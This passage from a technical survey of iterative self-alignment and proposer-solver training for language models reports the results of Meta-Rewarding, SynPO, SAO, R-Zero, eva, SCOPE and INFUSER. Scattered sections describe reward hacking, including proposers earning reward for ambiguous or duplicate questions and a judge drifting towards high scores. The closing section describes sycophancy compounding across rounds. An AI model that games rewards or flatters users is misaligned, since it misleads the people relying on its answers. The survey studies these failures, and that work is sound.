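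1. Take 5,000 prompts from a fixed set of 20,000 that Llama 2-Chat had written.
2. Sample seven answers to each prompt from the policy, have it score every answer 11 times, and average the scores.
3. Form a pair of answers, using a rule that favours short ones.
4. For each prompt, find the answer whose scores varied most. Show the policy two of its own judgements of that answer, in both orders, and ask which judgement applies the scoring guide more accurately. Repeat for the other pairs of judgements.
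5. Turn the results into ratings, much as chess players get ratings from their games, and pair the best judgement with the worst.
6. Train the policy with DPO on both kinds of pair. In rounds 3 and 4, skip steps 4 and 5 and use only the pairs of answers.

The length rule in step 3 treats answers with similar scores as equally good. If the best and worst answers to a prompt score $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$, the chosen response is the shortest one that scores at least

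$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max}+\rho\,S_{\min},$$

and the rejected response is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min}+\rho S_{\max}$. The developer sets $\rho$. With scores between 3 and 5 and $\rho=0.4$, the rule chooses the shortest answer that scores 4.2 or more and rejects the longest that scores 3.8 or less. Average length stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout.

For comparison, the researchers ran Self-Rewarding from the same starting point with the same kind of length control. These are the length-adjusted win rates:

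| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Self-Rewarding with length control | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |

Wu and colleagues credit the judge training for the difference. The timing makes this less certain, because the two methods were only 0.6 points apart after round 3, and most of the final gap opened in round 4, when neither method was training the judge directly. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1 per cent and Self-Rewarding at 27.3, each with a margin of error of about two points.

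Direct tests of the judge also show a modest effect. On 170 fixed pairs of answers, the final Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4 per cent of the time, and the Self-Rewarding judge agreed 53.0 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When each judge picked its own best and worst answers, GPT-4 agreed with both about equally often (64.5 and 64.4 per cent).

The judge training also created a bias toward high scores. When the model compared two judgements that gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63 per cent of the time in round 1 and 98 per cent in round 2. Training on those choices raised the judge's average score from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to separate good answers from better ones.

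### SynPO: rewriting instead of scoring

Dong and colleagues built SynPO, a four-round loop, around their keyword method for writing prompts, described earlier. Its main signal comes from a model that learns to improve answers, although a reward model still filters the results. The researchers ran it on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B after basic supervised fine-tuning. As seed data, they used 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback with answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

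1. Train a copy of the initial model to write a prompt from three keywords. Two come from the target prompt and one from an unrelated prompt, so that the model learns to ignore words that don't fit. Then give it keywords from web pages to produce 50,000 new prompts per round.
2. Have the current policy answer the seed prompts, and train another copy of the initial model to turn those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the response improver.
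3. Have the current policy answer the new prompts, and have the improver rewrite the answers.
4. Use each rewritten answer as the chosen response and the initial model's answer to the same prompt as the rejected one.
5. Keep only the pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen response much higher.
6. Train the initial model on the accumulated pairs and return to step 2 with the result as the current policy.

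From round 2 onwards, the rejected response is therefore an answer from the model before the loop began, rather than the draft that the improver rewrote. Training also restarts from that initial model each round, so it uses data that earlier policies helped to make, but not their parameters. This removes one way for a policy to move further from its starting point with every round.

Step 6 uses SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the chosen response above the rejected one by a set margin.

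Dong and colleagues tested every round on AlpacaEval 2 and on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests with fixed answers.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, length-adjusted win rate | 5.4% | 10.6% | 23.4% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, leaderboard average | 63.34 | 66.41 | 67.92 | 68.27 | 68.34 |
| Mistral 7B, length-adjusted win rate | 6.6% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% | 34.0% |
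| Mistral 7B, leaderboard average | 58.20 | 60.83 | 61.25 | 60.70 | 61.39 |

Llama's leaderboard average rose by 5 points, but 3 of them came from TruthfulQA, where its score went from 45.4 to 63.7. UltraFeedback draws on TruthfulQA, so the seed data may have included some of the test's questions. Without TruthfulQA, Llama's average rose from 66.9 to 68.9 in round 1 and only to 69.3 by round 4. Mistral's rose from 61.8 to 62.9 in round 1, then fell to 61.2 in round 3, below where it started, before recovering to 62.4. Much of the fall came from a lower GSM8K score. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to the reward models in step 5, since Mistral's was much smaller than Llama's.

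A developer could also train directly on the GPT-4 Turbo answers, without a loop. The best version Dong and colleagues tried gave Llama a length-adjusted win rate of 24.6 per cent, so the seed data alone could provide about 19 points of SynPO's 27-point gain. The remaining 7.5 points are the better estimate of what four rounds added. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the test, which could have favoured every model trained on its answers.

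### SAO: prompts, answers and preferences from one model

Yin and colleagues removed the seed data altogether. Their method, Self-Alignment Optimization (SAO), needs only a model that can already follow instructions and a public collection of personas. For the main experiment they used Gemma-2-9B-it:

1. Give the model 60,000 personas and have it write one prompt in the role of each.
2. Have it write two answers to every prompt.
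3. Have it compare the two answers and pick the better one.
4. Train it on the resulting pairs with SimPO.

The personas and the judging instructions stay fixed. No person labels data during the procedure, but Google had already aligned Gemma-2-9B-it, so SAO draws on whatever human feedback went into that training.

One round raised the length-adjusted win rate from 51.1 to 69.2 per cent, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The leaderboard average rose only slightly, from 74.28 to 74.41.

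The main experiment stops after that round. In a separate two-round test with Qwen2-72B as the judge, the raw win rate rose from 39.3 to 74.1 per cent in the first round and to 86.5 per cent in the second. The length-adjusted rate rose from 56.5 to 74.1 per cent over both rounds. Another run with the same raw win rate after round 1 had an adjusted rate of 70.3 per cent, so the second round probably added about 4 points to the adjusted rate, compared with 12 to the raw rate. Much of the raw gain in round 2 may therefore come from longer responses.

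Yin and colleagues also replaced Gemma's own verdicts with those of other judges. They report that self-judging worked best, with a raw win rate of 74.0 per cent, against 68.5 with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 52.8 with GPT-4o's. The length-adjusted win rate was slightly higher with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts (71.5 per cent) than with Gemma's own (70.3), but still lower with GPT-4o's (63.4).

Another experiment tested the effects of answer quality and judging quality separately. When Llama 3 8B wrote the answers and Gemma judged them, training on the pairs still raised Gemma's adjusted win rate from 56.5 to 67.3 per cent. With the roles reversed, Gemma's rate rose only to 58.4 per cent. But Llama's judgments were good enough to improve Llama, whose win rate rose from 22.9 to 33.3 per cent under SAO. A judge may only need to be good relative to the model it is training.

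### What the win rates leave unproved

The table below shows gains starting from the first round of preference training, which is round 2 for Self-Rewarding. The Self-Rewarding figures are raw win rates, and the others are length-adjusted.

| Loop | Human data or outside answers | Rounds | Gain in first round | Gain in last round | Main judge of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding | 3,200 human answers; 1,630 judging examples checked against human rankings | 3, the first supervised | 5.4 points | 5.1 points | GPT-4 |
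| Meta-Rewarding | The same kind of judging examples | 4 | 2.4 | 4.0 | GPT-4 |
| SynPO (Llama) | 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers | 4 | 5.2 | 3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| SAO (two-round test) | None after the model's original alignment | 2 | 13.8 | about 4 | Qwen2-72B |

The rows don't provide a fair ranking of the methods, because the models started at win rates between 5 and 57 per cent and faced different judges. They show that later rounds can still bring gains of several points on this benchmark, but not where the gains end, since no loop ran for more than four rounds. On Arena-Hard, both SynPO models had already peaked in round 3.

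In all four cases, a language model also measured the gains, so any preference it shared with the judge inside the loop, such as for confident, thorough-looking answers, would count as quality. Using several test judges helps only a little. Yin and colleagues tried three more, and all preferred the SAO model, but the length-adjusted gain ranged from 4.1 points with Llama 3.3 70B to 10.6 with Qwen2.5 72B. The direction of the result seems solid, at least among language models, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

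The only human evidence comes from 50 prompts that Yuan and colleagues judged themselves. On tests with fixed answers, which don't depend on a judge's taste, Self-Rewarding's scores fell slightly, SAO's barely changed, and SynPO's rose about 2 points on Llama when TruthfulQA is excluded. The loops seem to have mostly changed how the models present what they know.

There is even less evidence on honesty and harmlessness. TruthfulQA covers only one part of honesty. Dong and colleagues also tested Llama on a toxic-language benchmark, where its score rose from 68.8 to 75.2. None of the main results shows whether repeated rounds made a model better at declining dangerous requests, admitting uncertainty or keeping to a stated set of values.

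### Why fresh answers can beat a fixed dataset

Preference labels go out of date as the policy changes, which limits what a developer can gain by training once on a large fixed set of pairs instead of in repeated rounds. Suppose the policy often refuses to comment on the sister's dull novel, and the dataset pairs this refusal with good advice. DPO soon makes the refusal rare, and further training on that pair then corrects little. The policy's most common fault may now be a single line of criticism after four paragraphs of praise. Fresh samples from the policy would include that answer, which the old dataset lacks.

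Sampling again also raises the target. The best of four random answers is, on average, at the 80th percentile of the policy's current answers. If training made answers of that quality typical, the best of the next four would be even better, provided the judge could recognise it.

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) report in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that on-policy data explain only part of the advantage. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data. A larger reward model both labelled the original pairs and scored the final results, so its judgments were the experiment's standard for true quality. Ordinary DPO trained on the original pairs. Iterative DPO first used those pairs to train a separate preference model. It then ran three rounds, each on a third of the prompts, in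 which the policy wrote eight answers per prompt and the preference model selected the best and worst.

Iterative DPO performed better even though both methods started from the same labels, and processing labels through another model cannot add information about what the labeller prefers. According to the researchers, a separate preference model extracts more from the same labels than DPO does. DPO represents preferences through the probabilities of every token in a response, which makes it flexible enough to memorise labels the researchers had flipped at random. The preference model gives each response a single number and could not memorise the flipped labels. It also identified the best and worst of a group of new answers more accurately.

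Zhang and colleagues then tried to get this benefit without generating any new answers. Their method, DP3O, trains the preference model on the original pairs and uses its confidence to soften the labels. If the preference model gives the chosen response a probability $\hat p$ of being better, the training target is

$$q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. The loss for one pair is then

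$$-q\log p_\theta-(1-q)\log(1-p_\theta),\qquad p_\theta=\sigma\big(\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big).$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO, whose loss keeps falling as the margin inside the logistic function grows. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.6$, the target is 0.8, and the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2)\approx1.4$. A doubtful pair therefore stops changing the policy once its margin reaches about 1.4.

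The win rates below average two comparisons, one with the starting model's answers and one with the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Average win rate | Total training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O on the fixed pairs | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8% | – |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

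Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO. In this experiment, it closed half the gap in win rate and took 42 per cent less time. Iterative DPO beat a single pass over the fixed data only after all three rounds.

Its advantage also depended on good labels, because repeated rounds magnify whatever the preference model has learned, including mistakes. When the researchers flipped 30 per cent of the original labels, DP3O reached 59.6 per cent, iterative DPO 54.4 and ordinary DPO 49.1. With 45 per cent flipped, iterative DPO fell with each round, from 19.3 to 12.8 to 11.3 per cent, while ordinary DPO reached 37.6.

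Fresh answers can also be too poor to learn much from. If a weak model almost never writes a good answer to a prompt, on-policy sampling reveals its mistakes but is unlikely to supply a good answer. In one of Dong and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and worst. Four rounds of this produced a length-adjusted win rate of 14.2 per cent. A single pass over UltraFeedback, which contains answers from various models and preferences from GPT-4, produced 22.0 per cent.

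### A replication on newer models

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reran the Self-Rewarding procedure on four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models are newer than Llama 2 but much smaller, and they are well behind the leading models of 2026. GPT-5 rated the answers and checked the scores that the models gave themselves. Unlike the original study, this one included safety questions, which came from the SafeRLHF dataset.

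Self-rewarding was stable on the safety questions for the larger models, but the gain was small where Zhu and colleagues give exact figures. Over three rounds, the answer quality of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent, and its agreement with GPT-5 as a judge rose from 84.8 to 91.1 per cent. Yuan and colleagues had also found that answering and judging improved together. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5's verdicts to correct some of the model's wrong labels, quality reached 95.6 per cent, so the model's judging errors had prevented more than half of the possible gain.

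They also added errors on purpose, to find out how good the judge has to be:

| Judge's initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no added errors) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |

A drop of about 4 points in agreement removed nearly all the benefit, and a further drop of 8.5 points caused serious harm. The threshold is specific to this model and task, and a smaller Llama model had a different one.

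A control experiment shows why the harm was so large. Zhu and colleagues gave two copies of the model the same first update on the corrupted labels that agreed with GPT-5 72.1 per cent of the time. One copy then continued to judge itself, while the other used a frozen judge. By round 3, the self-judging copy had lost another 12.8 points of answer quality, compared with 0.1 for the copy with the frozen judge. Bad labels had damaged the judge along with the policy, and the damaged judge then produced worse labels. The shared parameters that let the judge improve as the policy trained in the original experiment can also make it deteriorate, and a developer who watches only the model's own scores might not notice.

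## Can the prompt writer learn alongside the model?

In the four loops above, the prompt writer gets no reward for writing prompts that help the policy learn. As the policy improves, more of the prompts may become too easy to teach it anything. To prevent this, a developer can alternate between training a proposer, which writes tasks, and a solver, which is the policy and answers them. A judge or an automatic check scores the answers. The solver gets a reward for good answers, and the proposer gets one for tasks of suitable difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model fills both roles, writing and solving programming tasks that a computer can check. A later section covers how such training affects safety.

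### Why half-solved tasks earn the most

Suppose the solver answers a task correctly with probability $p$, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $p$, and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)(0-p)^2=p(1-p).$$

With eight answers per task, the differences from the group average that GRPO learns from typically look like this:

| Success rate | Rewards | Difference from average | Variance |
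|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | eight 0s | 0 for every answer | 0 |
| 0.5 | four 1s, four 0s | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | eight 1s | 0 for every answer | 0 |

Tasks that the solver always or never solves therefore teach it nothing.

The variance also determines how much a small update can gain. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The success rate then rises from $p$ to

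$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},\qquad p'-p\approx\frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\ \text{ for large }\beta.$$

This gain is largest at $p=0.5$. Larger updates favour harder tasks, and with $\beta=0.5$ the best success rate is about 0.27.

The exact target may not matter much, though. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCOPE* that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives every group with both right and wrong answers the same total squared weight. The most important factor is then whether a group is mixed. With eight answers, the probability of a mixed group is 99 per cent at $p=0.5$ and 83 per cent at $p=0.2$, but only 8 per cent at $p=0.01$.

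Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, built a proposer's reward on this idea for mathematics. The proposer and solver start as copies of one base model. While the proposer trains, a frozen solver answers each of its questions ten times, and $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The reward is

$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|,$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. A question on which five answers match earns 1, and one on which all ten match earns 0. The proposer then stays frozen while the solver trains on its questions, with the most common answer as the label.

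Three rounds of training raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.1, but a fourth lowered it to 46.5. Training on questions from an untrained proposer produced about a third of the improvement for the 4-billion-parameter model and about two-thirds for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### eva: rewriting the most informative prompts

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, applied the two-player idea to preference training. Their method, eva, doesn't update the proposer's parameters, because the researchers thought that doing so directly could make training unstable. It instead selects and rewrites prompts in response to the policy's results:

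1. The policy answers each prompt several times, and a fixed reward model scores the answers.
2. The gap between the highest and lowest score becomes the prompt's weight.
3. A program samples prompts in proportion to their weights, so a gap of 0.6 makes a prompt three times as likely to be chosen as a gap of 0.2.
4. A language model rewrites the chosen prompts using the Evol-Instruct operations.
5. The policy answers the new prompts, and DPO trains it on the best and worst answer to each.

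The gap estimates regret, which is how far the policy's reward falls short of the best possible policy's. Since nobody knows what the best policy would write, the best sampled answer is used instead. A wide gap means the policy can answer well but doesn't do so reliably. If the policy never finds a good answer, the gap may be small even though the policy has much to learn.

Ye and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B-it, which won 41.3 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard. DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts raised this to 51.6 per cent. A further round with eva raised it to 60.1 per cent, about the same as a round on fresh UltraFeedback prompts (59.8). With three other preference-training methods, eva beat the fresh prompts by 1.2 to 6.1 points. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 55.0 to 55.4 per cent. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*,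 the conference version, reports the same headline results.

The researchers also varied the second round to find out which step mattered:

| Second round of DPO | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6% |
| Prompts sampled by gap, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| Prompts sampled uniformly, then rewritten | 57.5% |
| Prompts sampled by variance, then rewritten | 54.8% |
| Prompts sampled by gap, then rewritten (eva) | 60.1% |

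Rewriting without any selection produced 5.9 of the 8.5 points. Sampling by variance did worse than sampling uniformly, which counts against the argument about contrast, since the variance and the gap both measure how widely the scores are spread. Noise may explain some of this, as Arena-Hard scores had a margin of error of about two points in the Meta-Rewarding experiments.

Over several rounds, eva's prompts shifted towards mathematics and programming. That may suit Arena-Hard, but nothing in the method would bring back prompts about honesty or personal advice if those prompts had narrower reward gaps.

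### SCOPE: open-ended tasks with rubrics

SCOPE trains a proposer's parameters on tasks with no single right answer: long explanations, summaries, plans and pieces of writing based on a source document. Three copies of the same initial model take different roles. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task. The solver sees only the task and must search for the information it needs. The judge, which stays frozen, uses the article to write a rubric and grades the answers against that rubric.

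Each round has two stages:

1. **Train the proposer.** The judge checks that each task is based on the article and names things the solver can look up. The solver answers each task that passes eight times. If the average rubric score is $\bar g$, the proposer earns $1-2|\bar g-\frac12|$, plus a smaller reward for correct formatting. A task that fails the check earns only the formatting reward.
2. **Train the solver.** The updated proposer writes new tasks, and the solver trains on those that pass the check and have an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. It earns reward for meeting the rubric, with a penalty for excessive length.

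Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with GRPO training on about 9,000 curated prompts with rubrics written by stronger models. Each score below is an average across eight open-ended benchmarks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
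| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Three more rounds brought Qwen3-8B to 44.8, with the last adding only 0.4 points.

The researchers froze the proposer after round 1 in a separate run to test whether it has to keep learning. Over the next two rounds the solver gained only 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 under the full method. The frozen proposer's tasks had become too easy, as the theory predicts. The solver's average rubric score on them rose to 0.71, while under the full method it stayed near 0.5.

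However, the theory fits rubrics less well than right-or-wrong answers. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and every answer meets the same two. The average score is 0.5, so the proposer earns the full difficulty reward, but the solver learns nothing because all the scores are equal. The derivation in SCOPE shows only that the variance of the scores cannot exceed $\bar g(1-\bar g)$. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem when selecting tasks for the solver by keeping those with the widest spread of scores.

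### INFUSER: rewarding usefulness instead of difficulty

A difficult question isn't necessarily useful. The solver may fail half the time because the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards the proposer for questions that should improve the solver's results on a development set, a small group of verified questions that represent what the developer wants the model to do well. The development set consisted of 800 science questions from an existing benchmark.

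The method relies on gradients, which are lists of numbers that give the direction in which to change a model's parameters to increase a quantity. Let $J(\theta)$ be the solver's accuracy on the development set. If training on a question changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, then

$$J(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx J(\theta)+\nabla J(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta.$$

The question helps if its update points in a similar direction to the gradient $\nabla J$. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between $\nabla J$ and $v$, the update direction the question would produce:

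$$s=\frac{\nabla J\cdot v}{\|\nabla J\|\,\|v\|}.$$

For example, a model might have only two parameters and a development gradient of $(1,0)$. Training on one question would move the parameters in the direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$, and training on another would move them in the direction $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. R-Zero's formula gives both questions the full reward if the solver answers each correctly half the time. INFUSER gives the first 0.6 and the second −0.6, because training on the second would probably lower development-set accuracy.

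One training step runs as follows:

1. Calculate the solver's gradient on the development set.
2. Have the proposer read passages from science textbooks and write questions with reference answers.
3. Have the solver answer each question eight times, and mark the answers against the proposer's reference.
4. Calculate the update that each question would produce, and reward the proposer with its cosine.
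5. Update the proposer, then train the solver on the generated questions.

Neither model trains directly on the development questions, and the proposer never sees them. The development set and the textbook passages stay fixed throughout the 100 steps, while both models change.

Averaged over three runs, INFUSER raised the general reasoning score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 34.4 to 40.6, compared with 37.1 for R-Zero. On mathematics and physics, it raised the score from 26.1 to 31.5, compared with 28.5 for R-Zero. In a separate set of single runs, INFUSER gained 7.2 points on mathematics, compared with 2.6 when the same proposer was frozen and 3.3 with a frozen proposer four times as large. The larger proposer did better on medical questions, where its wider knowledge probably helped.

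A much simpler method, training the solver on the 800 development questions, was also fairly effective. The solver gained 6.1 points on mathematics and scored 38.4 per cent on other questions from the same source, slightly below INFUSER's 39.2 per cent.

INFUSER also needs enough development questions to estimate a useful direction. With a 4-billion-parameter model, sets of 100 and 200 questions produced average scores of 32.1 and 32.4, both below the 33.2 from a frozen proposer. The full set of 800 raised the average to only 33.5.

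### When bad questions earn a good reward

The half-success reward can't distinguish a question that the solver has partly learned to answer from one that has no right answer. Suppose the proposer asks whether someone is thinking of the number 1 or 2. The solver's guesses split about evenly, so R-Zero's formula gives the question close to the full reward, but the majority answer is only a guess. The same can happen with a request for advice. If someone writes "My sister asked about her novel. What should I say?" without giving their own opinion of it, the answers may differ only because they assume different opinions.

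*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) objects that R-Zero's reward measures only how uncertain the solver is. The paper aims to teach a model to use tools, and a question that leaves the solver uncertain may not require any.

R-Zero keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match. Huang and colleagues argue that very low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the label is unreliable. Without this filter, the general reasoning score fell from 31.2 to 26.7. But a question with two plausible readings could easily split the answers five to five and pass. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several versions of the solver, although an ambiguous question might also make them disagree.

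A proposer can also earn reward without teaching much by writing many near-copies of one successful question. Removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

A judge can also assess the question itself. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) bases one third of the proposer's reward on the question's clarity and solvability, one third on the solver's failure and one third on format. Questions with a quality score below 0.7 do not enter the training pool. A correctly formatted but unanswerable question with a quality score of 0.2, on which the solver always fails, would earn $(0.2+1+1)/3\approx0.73$. A clear question with a quality score of 0.9 and an average answer score of 0.9 would earn $(0.9+0.1+1)/3\approx0.67$. The filter keeps the unanswerable question out of the training pool, but the proposer still earns more for writing it. The judge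 is itself trained with a reward only for correctly formatted scores, which does not keep its assessments accurate.

In SCOPE, removing the checks on tasks made the proposer drift towards generic tasks unrelated to the source article. These tasks still received moderate rubric scores, so they earned a high difficulty reward. By round 3, Qwen3-8B scored 37.4, slightly below its starting score of 37.7. The damage appeared only in that round, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. A later section covers other safeguards, including human examples that stabilize the proposer.

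INFUSER has no separate check for ambiguity, but the proposer should get little reward for an ambiguous question if training on it doesn't help with the development set. An early question referred to "equation (14.2)" in lecture notes on membranes, which the solver couldn't see, and its reference answer was wrong. After 90 steps, the proposer used the same passage to write a question that included the equation and had a correct reference answer.

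In a broader test, GPT-5.4's lead over the untrained solver on the generated questions also grew, from 5.0 to 13.6 points over those 90 steps. The questions had therefore become better at separating a strong model from a weak one, which is hard to explain if they were just becoming more confusing.

### From checkable answers to values

R-Zero's gains carry over only partly to open-ended tasks. Chu and colleagues reran it on two Qwen models and found gains of 4.7 and 4.3 points on checkable tasks, but only 3.1 and 2.3 on open-ended ones. J-Zero, which trains on judge-scored tasks, gained 11.2 and 10.2 points on the open-ended tests. Its judge starts as an existing reward model, which contains information about people's preferences, so the method doesn't start from zero data as its name suggests.

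J-Zero also trains the judge on pairs of answers ranked by assumption, and the assumed ranking can be wrong. For example, it ranks an answer assembled from smaller subtasks above one written in a single attempt. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to compare such pairs, it preferred the assembled answer only 21 per cent of the time in the first round. The rate passed 50 per cent in round 4 and later reached 70 to 80 per cent. Even so, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds.

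SCOPE shows that judge-scored training can work, but its gains varied by type of task. Averaged over the three models, they were 11.1 points on research and scholarly questions, 4.3 on creative writing and 3.0 on helping users, which is the closest of these to alignment training. A judge with a rubric based on an article can check dates, names and amounts, but a question about whether to break a promise offers fewer such facts to check.

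Mixed results also mean something different when the task involves values. On a mathematics problem, they often show that the solver can find the right method but doesn't do so reliably. On a moral dilemma, they may show that the written values don't settle the question, or that the judge applies them inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues found that even strong models agree only moderately about whether answers comply with a specification. A proposer rewarded most for mixed results could therefore concentrate on cases where the labels are least reliable.

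The same reward would undervalue some serious failures. If a policy assists with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts, its success rate is 0.999 and the proposer gets a reward of only 0.002 for the prompt. A group of eight answers would include a failure less than 1 per cent of the time. The proposer gets no reward for a request that the policy always mishandles, because GRPO has no good answer to reinforce. A developer could still train the policy on a corrected answer, such as one written with reference to the constitution.

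INFUSER's approach might suit values better, because a developer could fill the development set with dilemmas that people have carefully reviewed, including rare and dangerous ones. The proposer would earn reward for prompts that move the policy towards the reviewed answers, however often the policy already succeeds on those prompts. But none of these papers tests this, and INFUSER's results suggest it would take several hundred dilemmas. Scoring free-form answers to them would probably require a judge, whose errors would affect the direction of every update.

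The main results for eva and SCOPE also include no separate score for refusing dangerous requests or admitting uncertainty. Kwan and colleagues warn that a proposer could write tasks that involve medical misinformation or repeat stereotypes from its source articles, and that training on these tasks could entrench the harm over several rounds. SCOPE's checks do not screen for such content.

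## In theory, do repeated rounds correct errors or compound them?

Later rounds can either outweigh a judge's mistake or train on it again. The mathematics of these loops suggests that random errors tend to average out over several rounds, while systematic errors grow. How fast they grow depends on what the developer resets after each round: the reference model, the training data or the policy's parameters.

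### How a small bias grows

Some loops keep the same judge throughout and make the latest policy the reference model after every round. If each round reaches its optimum, $T$ rounds of such a loop multiply the probabilities of the starting policy $\pi_0$ by $\exp(T\,r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a constant, as derived earlier. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for training on checkable answers. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) derives it for image generators and warns that it can lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the intended quality.

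Now suppose the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an undeserved bonus $b$ for some feature, such as flattery. Among answers of equal quality, each round multiplies the odds of the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $p_T$ is the share of answers with the feature after $T$ rounds, then

$$\frac{p_T}{1-p_T}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{T\,b}{\beta}\Big).$$

With $b/\beta=0.5$ and a feature that starts in 10 per cent of answers, the share grows as follows:

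| Rounds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the feature | 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% | 86% |

The judge is no more biased in round eight than in round one.

If a judge picks the flattering answer from an equally good pair with probability $P$, DPO's optimum multiplies the model's odds of giving that answer rather than the other by $(P/(1-P))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, a judge that picks the flattering answer 51.2 per cent of the time, instead of 50, would produce the growth in the table. A bias this small would be hard to notice, and many measured judge biases are larger. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the growth per round would be slower.

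True differences in quality compound in the same way. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the bonus for flattery is 0.05, and the judge also correctly deducts 0.03 because flattery makes the advice worse. The net bonus is 0.02, so flattery still spreads from 10 to 36 per cent of answers in eight rounds. If the deduction were larger than the bonus, the loop would gradually remove flattery.

Random errors, unlike biases, partly cancel over repeated rounds. If the judge adds an independent error of typical size $s$ to each score in each round, the total error after $T$ rounds has a typical size of only $\sqrt{T}\,s$, while a true difference in quality grows to $T$ times its original size. After four rounds, the quality difference has quadrupled but the noise has only doubled. Repetition therefore corrects random errors, but it doesn't shrink a bias relative to the quality difference, because both grow at the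 same rate.

Shu and colleagues emphasise that compounding can help. Suppose a policy writes a good answer 1 per cent of the time, and the judge's preference for it multiplies its odds by $e$ each round. Drawing 32 answers from the starting policy finds at least one good answer 27 per cent of the time. Drawing eight in each of four rounds, with the policy improving between rounds, finds one about 90 per cent of the time. But if the starting policy never writes a good answer, more rounds will not produce one.

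A test after one round can also mislead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a feature spreads if it is over-represented among high-reward answers, even if its average reward is lower. In the notation used here, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ must be higher for answers with the feature than for those without it. Suppose flattering answers score 0.1 or 0.9 equally often, plain answers always score 0.6, and $\beta=1$. One round lowers the share of flattering answers from 10 to 9.8 per cent. But later rounds give increasing weight to the highest scores, so the share reaches 16 per cent after four rounds and 38 per cent after eight.

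### Keeping the original reference model

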